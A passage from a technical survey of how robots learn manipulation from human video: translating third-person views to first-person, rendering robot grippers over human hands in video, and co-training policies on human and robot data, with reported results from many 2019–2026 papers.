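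UniSkill's skills last a fixed 20 frames, and the robot carries them out in order. People are often about twice as fast as robots, so a 20-frame human skill may contain movement that would take a robot 40 frames. Xu and colleagues also consider carrying out skills in a fixed order fragile, because the robot moves on even if a step has failed.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SeeTraceAct*, provide a stricter test on tasks that the robot has never practised. They rebuilt UniSkill and two other methods on the same vision-language-action model, trained them on 19 simulated kitchen tasks, and tested them on five others after one demonstration by a humanoid robot. UniSkill succeeded 11.3% of the time on an assorted set of tasks and 5.6% on a set with small targets, such as buttons. Its average of about 8.5% matched that of the underlying model, which had written instructions but no demonstration.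 This is a competing group's version of UniSkill, but the result suggests that on these tasks the skill vectors added almost no information beyond the written instructions.

Son and colleagues' own method, SeeTraceAct, succeeded 11.6% and 10.8% of the time. During training, it also predicts the path that the robot's gripper will take across the camera image, including when the gripper will leave the picture. When it predicted the path of the demonstrator's hand instead, its average success rate fell from 11.2% to 8.7%. On a real arm with human demonstrations, SeeTraceAct succeeded in 42.8% of attempts at six new tasks, compared with 33.3% for the best alternative. To train the real arm, Son and colleagues went back to paired data. For each of the four training tasks, they recorded 150 pairs in which a person and the robot started from the same scene.

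## Translating between third-person and first-person views

Even a robot that can match a person's skills to its own must act on what its camera shows. Most video of people comes from an outside (exocentric) camera, while many robots have cameras on their heads or wrists.

Suppose one camera films a hand from across the table and another sits on the robot's wrist. The back of the hand can hide the fingertips from the outside camera just as they close on a pen. The wrist camera shows that contact, but its narrow view may miss a cup until the arm turns toward it. An untouched pen stays in one place in the outside video but slides across the wrist camera's image whenever the arm moves. A pen also looks ten times as long from 20 cm away as it does from 2 m.

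In *Bridging Perspectives*, a survey of work on the two views, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) write that third-person cameras capture a person's whole body and surroundings, while first-person, or egocentric, cameras show only part of the wearer.

### Turning the camera or losing part of the scene

If a program knows the 3D position $p$ of every visible point, it can compute the view from another camera with

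$$p' = Rp + t,$$

where $R$ is a rotation and $t$ a shift. This step is reversible, so it loses nothing. An ordinary image doesn't record depth, so the program has to estimate $p$ first, but it can at least see the point. A hidden point gives it nothing to move. Park, Ye and Kwon (2025), in *EgoWorld*, give the example of a book whose inner pages face away from the outside camera. The reader sees those pages, so a program that generates the reader's view has to guess what is on them.

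*Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Klein, Weinberger and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition under which a set of camera views is enough for a learner to match the expert's reward. Let $\phi$ list the $d$ features that determine the reward, such as a pen's position $(x, y)$ on the table, and let camera $v$ show $A_v\phi$ for some matrix $A_v$. Stacking all the cameras' matrices gives $\bar A$. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features and $\bar A$ has rank $d$, a learner that exactly matches the expert's average features in every view earns the same reward as the expert.

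An overhead camera turned by 90 degrees still shows both coordinates, so its matrix has rank 2 and no second camera is needed. A camera at table height might show only $x$, so a learner could match that view with the pen anywhere along the line of sight. A second camera at right angles to the first supplies $y$. If the second camera is only slightly to one side of the first and shows $x + 0.1y$, the combined matrix still has rank 2, but the bound on lost reward for a given matching error is about 14 times as large as with cameras at right angles.

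The guarantee fails for rewards that depend on how features combine. Suppose a hand drops its pen as it passes over the cup, at step 5 in half of the demonstrations and at step 10 in the other half. One camera shows only the arm, another shows only the fingers, and the learner watches each demonstration through one of them. If the learner passes the cup at step 5 and lets go at step 10 half the time, and does the reverse the other half, it matches the statistics of both views but misses the cup every time. Klein and colleagues prove that such losses can be arbitrarily large relative to the expert's reward.

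### Choosing where to watch from

A robot that watches a live demonstration can sometimes move its camera. For chopping vegetables, Klein and colleagues point out, a side view shows how to move the knife and a front view shows where to put the fingers. Their learner picks a view before each demonstration. As in GAIL, a classifier tries to tell the learner from the expert, but here it judges each view separately. One of their selection rules picks the view that minimizes

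$$D_v - c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_v}},$$

where $D_v$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the learner's behaviour being the expert's, $N_v$ is how often the learner has used view $v$, $t$ counts all the recordings so far, and $c$ is a weight. The rule favours views in which the learner still looks wrong and views it has rarely tried. A blank view gives the classifier nothing to work with, so $D_v$ should stay near 0.5 and the rule has little reason to return to it.

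In 100 random gridworlds, choosing views actively beat choosing at random for about the first two thirds of the demonstrations. Another experiment used a simulated two-jointed arm with one informative view and five useless ones. The learner failed to learn when it chose views at random, and did best with a rule that favours dissimilar views, though no rule was best on every task. The expert and learner had the same body, and the learner had to see itself from the same angles as the expert, which a robot with only a head camera can't do.

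### Features that ignore the view

A robot that learns from recorded video can't move the camera. One option is to train features that are the same for both views. Time-contrastive networks do this with synchronised recordings. Xue and Grauman (2023), in *Learning Fine-grained View-Invariant Representations from Unpaired Ego-Exo Videos via Temporal Alignment*, need only separate videos of the same action, which different people can film in different places. Their method, AE2, works as follows:

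1. An existing detector finds the hands and the objects they are using.
2. A network combines features of those regions with features of the whole image to produce one embedding per frame.
3. Dynamic time warping aligns the frames of two videos, and training lowers the cost of the alignment.
4. The program plays one video backwards and aligns the pair again. Training penalizes the network if the backwards version costs less.

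With $X$ and $Y$ for the two sequences of embeddings and $\tilde X$ for the reversed one, the loss is

$$L(X,Y) + \lambda \max\big(L(X,Y) - L(\tilde X, Y),\, 0\big).$$

The second term addresses a weakness of temporal cycle-consistency (TCC), which allows one video to run in the opposite direction to the other.

To test the features, Xue and Grauman trained a simple classifier to recognise the stages of an action in third-person video, then ran it on first-person video. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed detections and false alarms into one number. A perfect score is 100.

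| Action | TCC | Global temporal alignment | AE2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking eggs | 52.3 | 58.4 | 71.7 |
| Pouring milk | 81.1 | 81.5 | 82.8 |
| Pouring other liquids | 42.9 | 60.0 | 65.6 |
| Tennis forehand | 32.9 | 81.8 | 85.7 |

Only the egg videos were fully synchronised. A time-contrastive network that used the synchronisation scored 56.9 on them, and AE2 scored higher without using it. AE2's gains over global alignment were small on the milk and tennis videos. On the tennis videos, global alignment, which enforces a common order, already achieved most of the improvement over TCC. The other pouring videos, which came from unrelated sources, were the hardest, and some attempts to find matching frames failed.

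These features encode the stage of an action, so they could support a progress reward like XIRL's. But a robot that uses them to detect the start of a pour still has to work out where to hold the bottle.

### Generating the missing view

EgoWorld produces a first-person image from a single outside image:

1. One network estimates the relative depth of every pixel, and another estimates the hand's shape and distance in metres. The program rescales the depths so that the two agree on the hand:

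$$s^* = \operatorname{median}_{\text{hand pixels}} \frac{D_{\text{hand}}}{D_{\text{scene}}}.$$

2. It converts the pixels into a cloud of coloured 3D points.
3. A third network predicts where the hand's joints would be in front of the person's own eyes. Comparing those positions with the joints seen from outside gives the rotation and shift between the two cameras.
4. The program moves the points into the first-person frame and projects them, which leaves an image full of holes.
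5. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, fills the holes. It also receives the predicted hand pose and a written description of the scene from a vision-language model.

If the hand is 0.3 units away on the relative scale and 0.6 m away according to the hand model, step 1 doubles every depth.

Park and colleagues tested EgoWorld on four datasets. On H2O, a dataset of two-handed tasks, they used objects absent from training. EgoWorld's average hand-joint error was 7.3 mm, compared with 8.0 mm for CFLD, an image generator that received the true hand layout. EgoWorld also had a lower FID (41 against 60), meaning that its images as a group were closer to real ones. On Ego-Exo4D, a more varied collection of skilled activities, its joint error rose to 14.0 mm.

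The written description mattered more than the hand pose. FID was 56 without either, 55 with the pose alone, and 44 with the description alone. When given partly wrong descriptions, the model changed the objects' appearance to match but kept the slope of the table correct. A description can specify that a hidden object is a cup, but probably not exactly where the fingertips touch it.

For each point on a reconstructed hand, *Exo2EgoHOI* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes the distance and direction to the nearest parts of the object and a score for likely contact. It draws these values in the first-person view to guide a video generator. Unlike EgoWorld, it receives the path of the first-person camera as an input. The table compares it with EgoX, an earlier video generator that the group retrained on the same data.

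| Measure | EgoX, ARCTIC-HOI | Exo2EgoHOI, ARCTIC-HOI | EgoX, Ego-Exo4D | Exo2EgoHOI, Ego-Exo4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of generated and real object (1 is perfect) | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Joint error after aligning each frame | 22 mm | 10 mm | 76 mm | 94 mm |
| Joint error after one alignment per video | 326 mm | 314 mm | 1,928 mm | 1,749 mm |

ARCTIC-HOI is the group's own test set of hands handling objects. Aligning each frame removes any error in the hand's position, orientation and size, leaving only errors in the shape of the fingers. Park and colleagues' figures use the same alignment. With one alignment for the whole video, the average error on ARCTIC-HOI is about 31 cm. Some of that probably comes from the program that measures the hands, since it estimates depth from single images. Still, a robot that copied these positions could form the right grip but miss the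 object.

In the same tests, EgoWorld's per-frame error on ARCTIC-HOI was 58 mm, far above its published results, and the hand detector couldn't reliably find hands in EgoWorld's Ego-Exo4D videos. The comparison puts EgoWorld at a disadvantage because Zhai and colleagues couldn't retrain it on their data. Their own system still fails when something hides most of the hand or object, and with thin, jointed objects such as scissors.

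### Reconstructing the movement in 3D

A robot that copies a movement doesn't need a convincing picture of it. A program can reconstruct the person's body in 3D and describe the movement relative to the body itself. If $p_w$ and $p_b$ are the positions of the wrist and pelvis, and $R_b$ is the orientation of the pelvis, then

$$q = R_b^{\top}(p_w - p_b)$$

gives the wrist's position as seen from the pelvis. The camera's position and angle cancel out. A wrist 30 cm in front of the pelvis has the same $q$ whether the camera stands in front of the person or behind.

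Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ExoActor*, use 3D reconstruction to control a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.3 m tall. The outside video in their system is generated rather than recorded:

1. An image editor replaces the robot in a photograph of the scene with a person in the same pose.
2. A language model breaks the instruction into small actions, and a video generator shows the person carrying them out.
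3. One program recovers the 3D movement of the body, and another estimates the hand poses and labels each hand open, half-open or closed.
4. A general-purpose controller makes the robot follow the movement while keeping its balance.

In the case studies, the robot walked around chairs, sat down and lifted a box without any new demonstrations. The controller's only inputs are the robot's own state and the movement to follow, so it can't correct the robot's reach if the box isn't where it was in the video. The formula for $q$ has the same limitation, because it places the hand relative to the body and doesn't account for the object.

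### Moving the camera from one head to another

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*, avoid most of the hidden-scene problem by putting the same model of camera on the person's head and the robot's. Their system, EgoHumanoid, also uses the G1, so the main difference in viewpoint is height.

To align the views, a program estimates the 3D position of each pixel and projects the scene again from a viewpoint 25 cm lower. A diffusion model fills the gaps in the new image. A shift this small leaves far less to fill in than moving the viewpoint from across the room would. During training, the program varies the shift by up to 5 cm so that the policy tolerates different heights.

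To align the actions, the program records how the wrists move relative to the pelvis from one frame to the next, so differences in arm length matter less. It converts the path of the pelvis into simple commands such as "forward", "turn left" and "squat", and the curvature of the fingers into "open" or "closed".

The group then fine-tuned a vision-language-action model on 100 robot and 300 human demonstrations per task. In the laboratory, the average share of task stages completed rose from 59% with robot data alone to 78% with both. In homes, shops and similar settings that appeared only in the human data, it rose from 31% to 82%. The table gives success rates in those settings for some of the stages. A robot has to complete each stage to reach the next.

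| Stage | Robot data only | Human data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a pillow to the bed | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Place the pillow | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| Pick up a toy from a surface | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Turn and carry the toy to another table | 0% | 45% | 60% |
| Push a cart to a display, then grasp a toy | 15% | 5% | 60% |

Walking and rough placement transferred well from people. The precise grasp needed both kinds of data.

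Removing the view alignment lowered scores on all four tasks, especially the two where objects stood at different heights. Shi and colleagues don't isolate the effect of the action alignment. Removing it would be hard because joint training needs a common action format. They do note that the alignment's match between hand and gripper orientation is ambiguous, so the policy has trouble with precise rotations.

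### Whether multimodal models can relate the two views

A general model that could already interpret both views might make some of these methods unnecessary. *EgoExoBench* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 multimodal models, which take both text and video, on 7,330 four-option questions about pairs of first-person and third-person videos. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 48.0% correctly. On a sample of 330 questions, people scored 90.1% with three minutes per question and 64.6% with one.

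The results on movement matter most for imitation. Models were given a direction of movement in first-person video and had to pick the third-person clip that matched it. The best model scored 37%, compared with 25% for guessing and 96.7% for people. Models were better at identifying the camera wearer in the third-person view, with o4-mini scoring 73.8%. Asking models to reason step by step usually lowered their scores. In one example, GPT-4o worked out that the wearer stood next to someone in a blue jacket, but then wrongly chose the person in the jacket as the wearer.

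All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so these scores don't show the limit of current models. Adding an outside video of a demonstration raised accuracy by 8 to 9 points for two of the three models tested on predicting the wearer's next action.

### Is it better to record in first person?

First-person recording has an obvious advantage for new data, because nobody has to reconstruct a contact that the camera saw. In Shi and colleagues' project it was also quick, at 40 seconds per human demonstration compared with 62 for steering the robot. The progress on real robots also favours it:

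| Work | Starting material | Output | Robot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and Grauman | Unpaired outside and first-person video | Shared features | None |
| Park and colleagues | One outside image | First-person image | None |
| Zhai and colleagues | Outside video and a camera path | First-person video | No results reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | Generated outside video | 3D body and hand movement | Case studies on a humanoid |
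| Shi and colleagues | First-person video and body tracking | Lowered view and robot commands | Four tasks on a humanoid |
| *EgoMirror* (2026) | First-person video | Robot head and wrist views, with actions | Five tasks, with results comparable to real-robot demonstrations |

None of these projects trained a robot on recorded third-person video translated into first person. Sermanet and colleagues' pouring robot learned from a third-person view, but their network needed synchronised recordings.

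First-person recording doesn't remove the problem completely. EgoMirror still has to generate the wrist view, and Shi and colleagues had to lower the camera. Their demonstrators wore a headset and five body trackers, and had to avoid swaying, hold their wrists consistently and keep their hands in view, even when that felt unnatural. Ordinary head-camera footage often wouldn't meet those requirements.

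There is already a huge amount of third-person video, and it shows the legs and posture that a head camera misses. *EgoExo-WM* (2026) applies it to first-person world models, which predict what the wearer's camera will see. For a task like clearing a table, a robot could learn the order of the steps and where things should end up from existing third-person video, and learn how to grip a wet plate from a smaller set of first-person recordings.

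## Editing human video to show a robot

Changing the camera view still leaves a human hand in the picture, and a policy trained on images of hands may fail when the images show a gripper instead. A program can avoid this by replacing the person's arm with a robot's in every frame, so the video looks like a demonstration on the robot.

### Translating images of people into images of robots

*AVID* (Smith, Dhawan and colleagues, 2019) used an early form of this idea to teach a robot arm to operate a coffee machine from 30 videos of a person. It translated the images with CycleGAN, which learns from two unpaired collections of images. One collection showed people doing the task or moving around the scene, and the other showed the robot moving at random.

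A network $G$ turns a human image $x$ into a robot image, and a network $F$ turns a robot image $y$ into a human one. As in xDIO, discriminators check that the results look real, and a cycle-consistency loss penalizes errors in the round trip:

$$\lVert x - F(G(x))\rVert_1 + \lVert y - G(F(y))\rVert_1.$$

The robot then learned the task in stages:

1. The user picked the frame that completed each stage, such as the cup standing in the machine, and $G$ translated it.
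2. For each stage, the group trained a classifier to distinguish these translated frames from other robot images. The logarithm of its success probability served as the reward.
3. The robot planned movements that would raise this reward, using a learned model of how its actions change the scene.
4. When the classifier's probability passed 0.8, a person pressed a key to confirm or reject the success. After a failure, the robot tried to return to the previous stage and start again.

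With about 180 minutes of robot interaction, the arm completed the coffee task in eight of ten attempts. For the last stage, it only had to get within 5 cm above the button, close enough for a programmed movement to press it. The arm also fetched a cup from a drawer in seven of ten attempts.

Generated pixels can mislead the robot because neither part of the training checks that the gripper is where the hand was. If $G$ drew every gripper 3 cm too far left and $F$ shifted it back, the round trip would reproduce the original image exactly, and each translated image could still look real. Some of the translated frames contained a displaced gripper or a deformed cup. A classifier trained on such frames can reward the wrong position, which is one reason the person had to check for false successes. This took 131 key presses for the coffee task and 126 for the cup task.

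Using only one frame per stage also limited the effect of translation errors. A robot trained by cloning behaviour from whole translated videos never finished either task. Translation was not the only cause, because the robot also failed to finish when the same cloning method used real robot videos.

### Rendering the robot in place of the arm

Newer methods calculate where the gripper should be and then draw it there. In *Phantom* (2025), Lepert, Fang and Bohg use this approach to train a policy directly, with no reward and no practice on the robot. Their demonstrators work in front of a depth camera and pick things up only between thumb and index finger. The program converts each frame as follows:

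1. **Estimate the hand pose.** A network called HaMeR predicts 21 points on the hand and a mesh of 778 points. It captures the hand's shape well but often misjudges its position in space, so the program moves the mesh to fit the depth camera's measurements.
2. **Derive a gripper pose.** With $x_{th}$ and $x_{in}$ for the tips of the thumb and index finger, the gripper's position and opening are

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_{th}+x_{in}), \qquad g = \lVert x_{th}-x_{in}\rVert.$$

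   The direction of the thumb and a plane fitted through both fingers give the gripper's orientation.

3. **Remove the arm.** One network marks the pixels that belong to the arm, and another fills them with a plausible background, a step known as inpainting.
4. **Render the robot.** A simulator draws the robot with its gripper in the calculated pose. The depth measurements show which parts of it should be hidden behind objects.
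5. **Train the policy.** The edited frames become the observations and the gripper poses become the actions for behaviour cloning.

Suppose the two fingertips are 6 cm apart on either side of a 6 cm block. A gripper that closes to exactly 6 cm touches the block but does not squeeze it. To reduce slipping, the program changes the narrowest 20% of the gripper openings in each demonstration to "fully closed", so the gripper keeps pressing when the block stops it.

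When the trained policy runs, the program draws the rendered robot over the real one in each camera image, so the policy receives images of the same artificial-looking robot it was trained on.

### Which edits matter

The group compared this method with two other ways of editing and with unedited video. The first blacks out the human arm and draws the robot over it. During testing, it also needs a generative model to add an arm-shaped black area to the robot's images. The second blacks out the arm and draws a red line along it, as in EgoMimic, an earlier system for learning from human and robot demonstrations together. Each policy trained on about 270 to 310 human videos of its task and attempted the task 25 times.

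| Task | Inpainting and rendered robot | Black mask and rendered robot | Black mask and red line | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a book in a container | 92% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Stack two cups | 72% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Tie a rope around a cleat | 64% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Turn a box onto another face | 72% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Sweep up more than two of six pieces | 72% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Sweep up more than four of six pieces | 40% | 68% | 0% | 0% |

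The methods that showed a robot did similarly well overall, but the black mask made the policy take 73% longer to run. The zeros for the red line are weak evidence of how well EgoMimic works as a whole, because EgoMimic also learns from robot data and its robot arm lines up much more closely with the human arm.

Cleanly filling in the background helped less than showing the robot at all. When sweeping in an unfamiliar lounge, the policy succeeded 84% of the time with high-quality inpainting, 76% with a crude version that left visible marks, and 60% with the human arm blacked out. The policy, trained on 950 videos recorded in many different places, also succeeded 72% of the time on a lawn it had never seen.

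Human videos were somewhat less useful than the same number of robot demonstrations. For sweeping in one scene, 100 human videos gave a success rate of 64%, compared with 88% for 100 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot. This difference was not statistically significant, with only 25 attempts in each case. Tripling the number of human videos to 300 raised the rate to 84%.

### Editing videos that nobody staged

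Phantom needs a depth camera, a viewpoint close to the robot's, and people who use a pinch grasp. *Masquerade* (Lepert, Fang and Bohg, 2025) adapts Phantom's pipeline to Epic Kitchens, a dataset of head-camera videos of people doing ordinary kitchen work. These videos have no depth measurements, so the hand's distance from the camera is too uncertain to calculate reliable robot commands. The hand's position within the image is more dependable.

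The edited videos therefore train only the visual part of the policy, which learns to predict where the rendered grippers will appear in the image over the next several frames. A second stage adds 50 real robot demonstrations of each task and minimizes

$$L = L_{2D} + \lambda L_{policy},$$

where $L_{2D}$ is the error in the predicted image positions and $L_{policy}$ is the error in the robot's actions. Keeping the first term is a form of co-training. (Other methods co-train on human and robot data without editing the images.)

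The group used 675,000 edited frames and tested two robot arms on three tasks, such as nesting pots, with three unfamiliar scenes per task. Each task had three parts, each worth a third of the score. The average score was 74%, compared with 12% for policies built on other visual networks.

The other networks differed in several ways, so the clearest evidence for editing comes from removing one component at a time. Training on the same videos without the robot overlays sharply lowered performance on all three tasks. Removing the edited videos once policy training began had the same effect, because the visual network lost what it had learned from them. On the pot task in one new scene, the score fell from 68% to 2%.

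Co-training with 10% of the edited videos gave 26%, and using half gave 47%. The paper describes the growth as logarithmic, but doubling from half the videos to all of them added as much as the fivefold increase from 10% to half. More video clearly helped, but with 25 attempts per result, the shape of the curve is uncertain.

### Missed contacts and wrong overlaps

Masquerade's edited frames still contain many errors. Masquerade sets the gripper's pose from the shape of the hand and ignores where the hand touches the object. If someone lifts a bottle between thumb and middle finger with the index finger raised, the edited video may show the bottle rising beside a gripper that isn't holding it. Because it has no depth measurements, Masquerade also draws the whole gripper in front of the scene, including any gripper finger that should be behind the bottle.

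Cheng, He and Zhu (2026), in *Robotizing Human Videos with Physically Consistent Interactions*, correct the contacts first:

1. One network finds the hand and the object it is using, and the program calculates the centre of the object in the image.
2. Another network combines that centre with the hand mesh to estimate how likely each of the 778 points is to be touching the object.
3. The average of the thumb's contact points gives the position of one side of the gripper.
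4. For the other side, the program averages the contact points on the remaining fingers that roughly face the thumb.
5. It smooths both positions over time to reduce jitter.

A point faces the thumb if $n \cdot d > 0.3$, where $n$ is the unit vector pointing out from the skin at that point and $d$ is the unit vector towards the thumb's contact. The angle between them must therefore be less than about 73 degrees. This excludes points on the back or far side of a finger, which could not press the object against the thumb.

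To correct the overlaps, the program estimates the depth of the scene after removing the hand. It keeps a gripper pixel only if

$$D_{scene} \ge D_{robot}.$$

If the bottle is 50 cm from the camera and the gripper's finger is 55 cm away, the bottle hides the finger. Using the original frame for this comparison would cause errors, because the human hand would count as an object in front of the gripper. The comparison applies only to the gripper, so the rest of the robot still covers objects that should hide it.

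Cheng and colleagues compared the two editing methods on four simulated tasks, using the same human videos and 50 robot demonstrations per task. The table gives success rates over 100 attempts in scenes with irrelevant objects that were not in the robot demonstrations.

| Task | Robot data only | Masquerade's editing | Corrected editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust a bottle | 15% | 37% | 70% |
| Grab a roller | 1% | 12% | 33% |
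| Place a burger and fries | 21% | 23% | 43% |
| Shake a bottle | 29% | 22% | 37% |
| Average | 16.5% | 23.5% | 45.75% |

Without the extra objects, the corrections raised the average only from 65.5% to 68%. With a different visual network, they raised the average in cluttered scenes from 43.75% to 59.25%, but success at shaking a bottle fell from 36% to 21%.

Both corrections helped in clutter. For the network in the table, the average fell to 30.25% without the contact correction and to 35.75% without the depth test. But in clean scenes, dropping the contact correction slightly raised the average. As in Masquerade, the edited videos trained only the visual network, and the real robot demonstrations supplied all the actions. The gains therefore suggest that more accurate images help a policy work in clutter. The results don't show whether the corrected grasps would hold an object.

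On a real Franka arm, the corrected method picked up a sponge among distracting objects in eight of ten attempts, compared with seven for Masquerade's editing and five for robot data alone. All three methods did poorly at picking up a box, with two, two and one successes in clutter and no more than four with nothing else on the table. The robot had to reach down to the right height for the box, but its single camera gave it little information about depth as it moved, and better training images could not supply that information.

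### What other editing methods require

*DexStitch* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) extends contact correction to a five-fingered robot hand. A network estimates from ordinary colour video which human fingers touch the object and where. The program first matches the robot hand's overall shape to the human's, then moves each robot fingertip that should touch the object towards the human's contact points.

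DexStitch needs no depth measurements or 3D model of the object, because it uses the same contacts to determine what should overlap. It assumes the thumb is in front of the object and the other touching fingers are behind it. This works for a hand wrapped around a bottle, but not for a pinch grasp or a hand reaching down from above.

DexStitch needs some robot data. It combines about 240 converted human recordings with 32 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot. In sequences of four household skills, always in the same order, 77.5% of the skills succeeded. The rate was 5% without the robot demonstrations and 35% without the human videos.

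Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EgoEngine*, need no robot demonstrations but much more information about the scene. They record people with camera glasses, estimate depth, and use a 3D model of each object to build a copy of the scene in a simulator. The program transfers the person's hand movement to a robot hand, then adjusts it in simulation until the object moves as it did in the video. The main reward for this adjustment is

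$$r = C - \sqrt{\lambda_p d_p^2 + \lambda_R d_R^2},$$

where $d_p$ is how far the simulated object is from its position in the video, and $d_R$ is the difference in its orientation. A simulated attempt ends if the error exceeds $C$. The program discards this reward after the conversion, and the robot learns a policy from the corrected movements.

To save computing time, EgoEngine works in chunks of 20 steps. It first replays the transferred movement, searches for small corrections if that fails, and uses reinforcement learning only if the corrections also fail. On 20 recordings of four tasks, replay alone succeeded in simulation 10% of the time and small corrections 20%. Using reinforcement learning throughout and mixing the three methods both reached 90%, but mixing them produced 22% more demonstrations per hour.

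*EgoMatrix* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) also produces movements in simulation, but it renders the objects along with the robot hands instead of drawing a robot over the original frame. It can then show the same movement against many backgrounds without changing the contacts.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Embodiment Gap*, return to generating pixels and need only a picture of the robot's hand, not a 3D model. One network computes a "task" vector from a written description and the paths of the human hand and the object. Another computes a "body" vector from a picture of the hand. During training, a video generator learns to reconstruct the original video from both vectors, while an extra loss reduces the information they share. To edit a video, the program keeps the task vector and replaces the body vector with one computed from the picture of the robot's hand.

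The resulting videos scored better than Phantom's on measures of realism, but those measures don't show whether the robot touches the object in the right place. In a simulated grasping test, a policy trained on the videos had a slightly lower prediction error (0.189) than a policy from a method that doesn't edit images (0.201). Li and colleagues don't report success rates for either policy.

| Method | What it needs besides colour video | Robot demonstrations | What the edited data provide |
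|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom | Depth camera, similar viewpoint, pinch grasps | None | Images and gripper commands |
| Masquerade | Hand locations and camera parameters | 50 per task | Images and gripper positions within them |
| Cheng and colleagues | The same, plus object masks and estimated depth | 50 per task | Images and gripper positions within them |
| DexStitch | Calibrated camera, skill labels, wrapped grasps | 32 in total | Images and commands for an arm and hand |
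| EgoEngine | Depth, 3D object models and a simulator | None | Images and commands adjusted in simulation |
| Li and colleagues | Hand and object paths, a picture of the robot's hand | None for the editing | Images |

### What editing cannot fix

An edited frame can look right even if the robot could not perform the movement. If a hand scoops up five pens, Phantom's program would draw a gripper midway between the thumb and index finger, with all five pens moving with it. The matching commands close the gripper once, move it to the cup and open it, which might deliver only one pen. Lepert and colleagues acknowledge that Phantom works only when the robot can use the same strategy as the person, and that the robot may hit something the human hand avoided. Screening out such demonstrations requires a separate check of what the robot can do.

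Editing also can't add grip force, which video doesn't record. Liu and colleagues trained policies for a real robot hand on four tasks to measure how much correcting the actions matters.

| Training data | Put a bottle on a plate | Put a cube in a drawer | Hold a bottle to a flower | Hammer a nail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom's editing | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| EgoEngine | 40% | 35% | 70% | 60% |
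| Robot demonstrations | 80% | 80% | 70% | 25% |

Phantom's editing was designed for two-fingered grippers, which puts it at a disadvantage here. Comparing versions of EgoEngine is more informative. Its average success rate was 51% with edited images and corrected actions, and 43% with corrected actions but unedited images. With edited images but uncorrected actions, the robot succeeded only a few times, all on the drawer task. The uncorrected movements either pressed too weakly to grasp the object or left it at the wrong angle.

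Unedited images worked much better here than in Phantom's tests, probably because the person and the robot wore the same glasses and a five-fingered robot hand looks more like a human hand than a gripper does. How much editing helps therefore depends on how different the two bodies look.

A simulator can find a force that moves the object correctly, but the result depends on the assumed weight and friction. Liu and colleagues varied each object's mass by up to 20% either way to make the movements more robust. That covers small errors in the assumed mass, but an opaque 300-gram mug can look the same with 300 ml of tea inside, which doubles its weight.

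## Training one policy on human and robot data

Co-training trains one policy on recordings of people and robots together, treating the person as another kind of robot. The human hand stays in the video instead of being edited out. Every moment of human video then needs an action label in a format that also fits robot recordings.

### From a hand to an action label

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, recorded people with a head-mounted phone and computed the labels as follows:

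1. One program tracks the camera's movement through the room, which gives its pose $C_t$ at step $t$.
2. A hand-tracking network locates 17 points on each hand. Points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger define a single position and orientation, $H_t$, measured from the camera. The program treats this palm pose as an end-effector, the part of a robot arm that carries the gripper.
3. The program converts the palm pose to room coordinates, $W_t = C_tH_t$, and expresses each upcoming pose relative to the current one:

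$$a_i = W_t^{-1}\,W_{t+i}.$$

The robot's arm actions use the same relative format, which gives a 12 cm reach the same label whether it starts 30 cm or 50 cm from the camera. Without the camera's pose, leaning 10 cm towards a motionless hand would look like pulling the hand back by 10 cm.

The tracker's average error was about 25 mm on one public dataset and 49 mm on another, several times the width of a pen. Using relative labels removes most of a constant error, but not an error that changes during the reach.

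Kareer and colleagues leave the gripper unlabelled in the human data, because it is hard to judge how open a hand is while it handles something. Their policy learns when to open and close from robot recordings alone. Other methods, like Phantom, estimate the label from the distance $d$ between the tips of the thumb and index finger. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *EasyMimic*, use

$$g = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{d-d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}},\,0,\,1\right),$$

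where 0 means closed and 1 means open. With limits of 2 cm and 10 cm, fingertips 6 cm apart give a half-open gripper. But they could be squeezing a 6 cm block or hovering on either side of a pen, and the formula can't tell which.

A robot hand with many joints needs more detail. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) converts 21 points on the human hand into 22 joint angles for a robot hand. When trained on wrist motion alone, the robot did poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing its hand too early. Labels based on fingertip positions helped on some tasks, but small errors in those positions led to implausible joint angles and unstable grasps.

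Even rough hand-motion labels can help a model learn more from human video than it would from the images alone. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, tested this with a model that predicts future video as well as actions. They trained it on 1,000 hours of human video, then on robot demonstrations, and tested it in simulated scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds. It succeeded 13.0% of the time when it had learned only to predict the human video, and 34.8% when about half of that video also had hand-motion labels. In a separate test with four datasets, converting all the labels to the same axes raised success from 43.2% to 52.2%.

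### One loss for two bodies

The co-training loss adds the error on robot recordings to the error on human ones. Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, in *EgoVerse*, use flow matching, in which a network learns to turn random noise into an action:

$$L = L_{\text{robot}} + L_{\text{human}}, \qquad L_e = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x_\tau,\tau,o) - (a_0-a_1)\big\rVert^2, \qquad x_\tau = \tau a_0 + (1-\tau)a_1.$$

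Here $a_1$ is the recorded action, $a_0$ is noise, $o$ is the camera and sensor readings, and $\tau$ sets how much noise is in the mixture. If the recorded movement is 3 cm and the noise is −1, the halfway mixture is 1 and the network should output −4. When the policy runs, it starts from noise and moves in the opposite direction to the network's output, here from −1 to 3.

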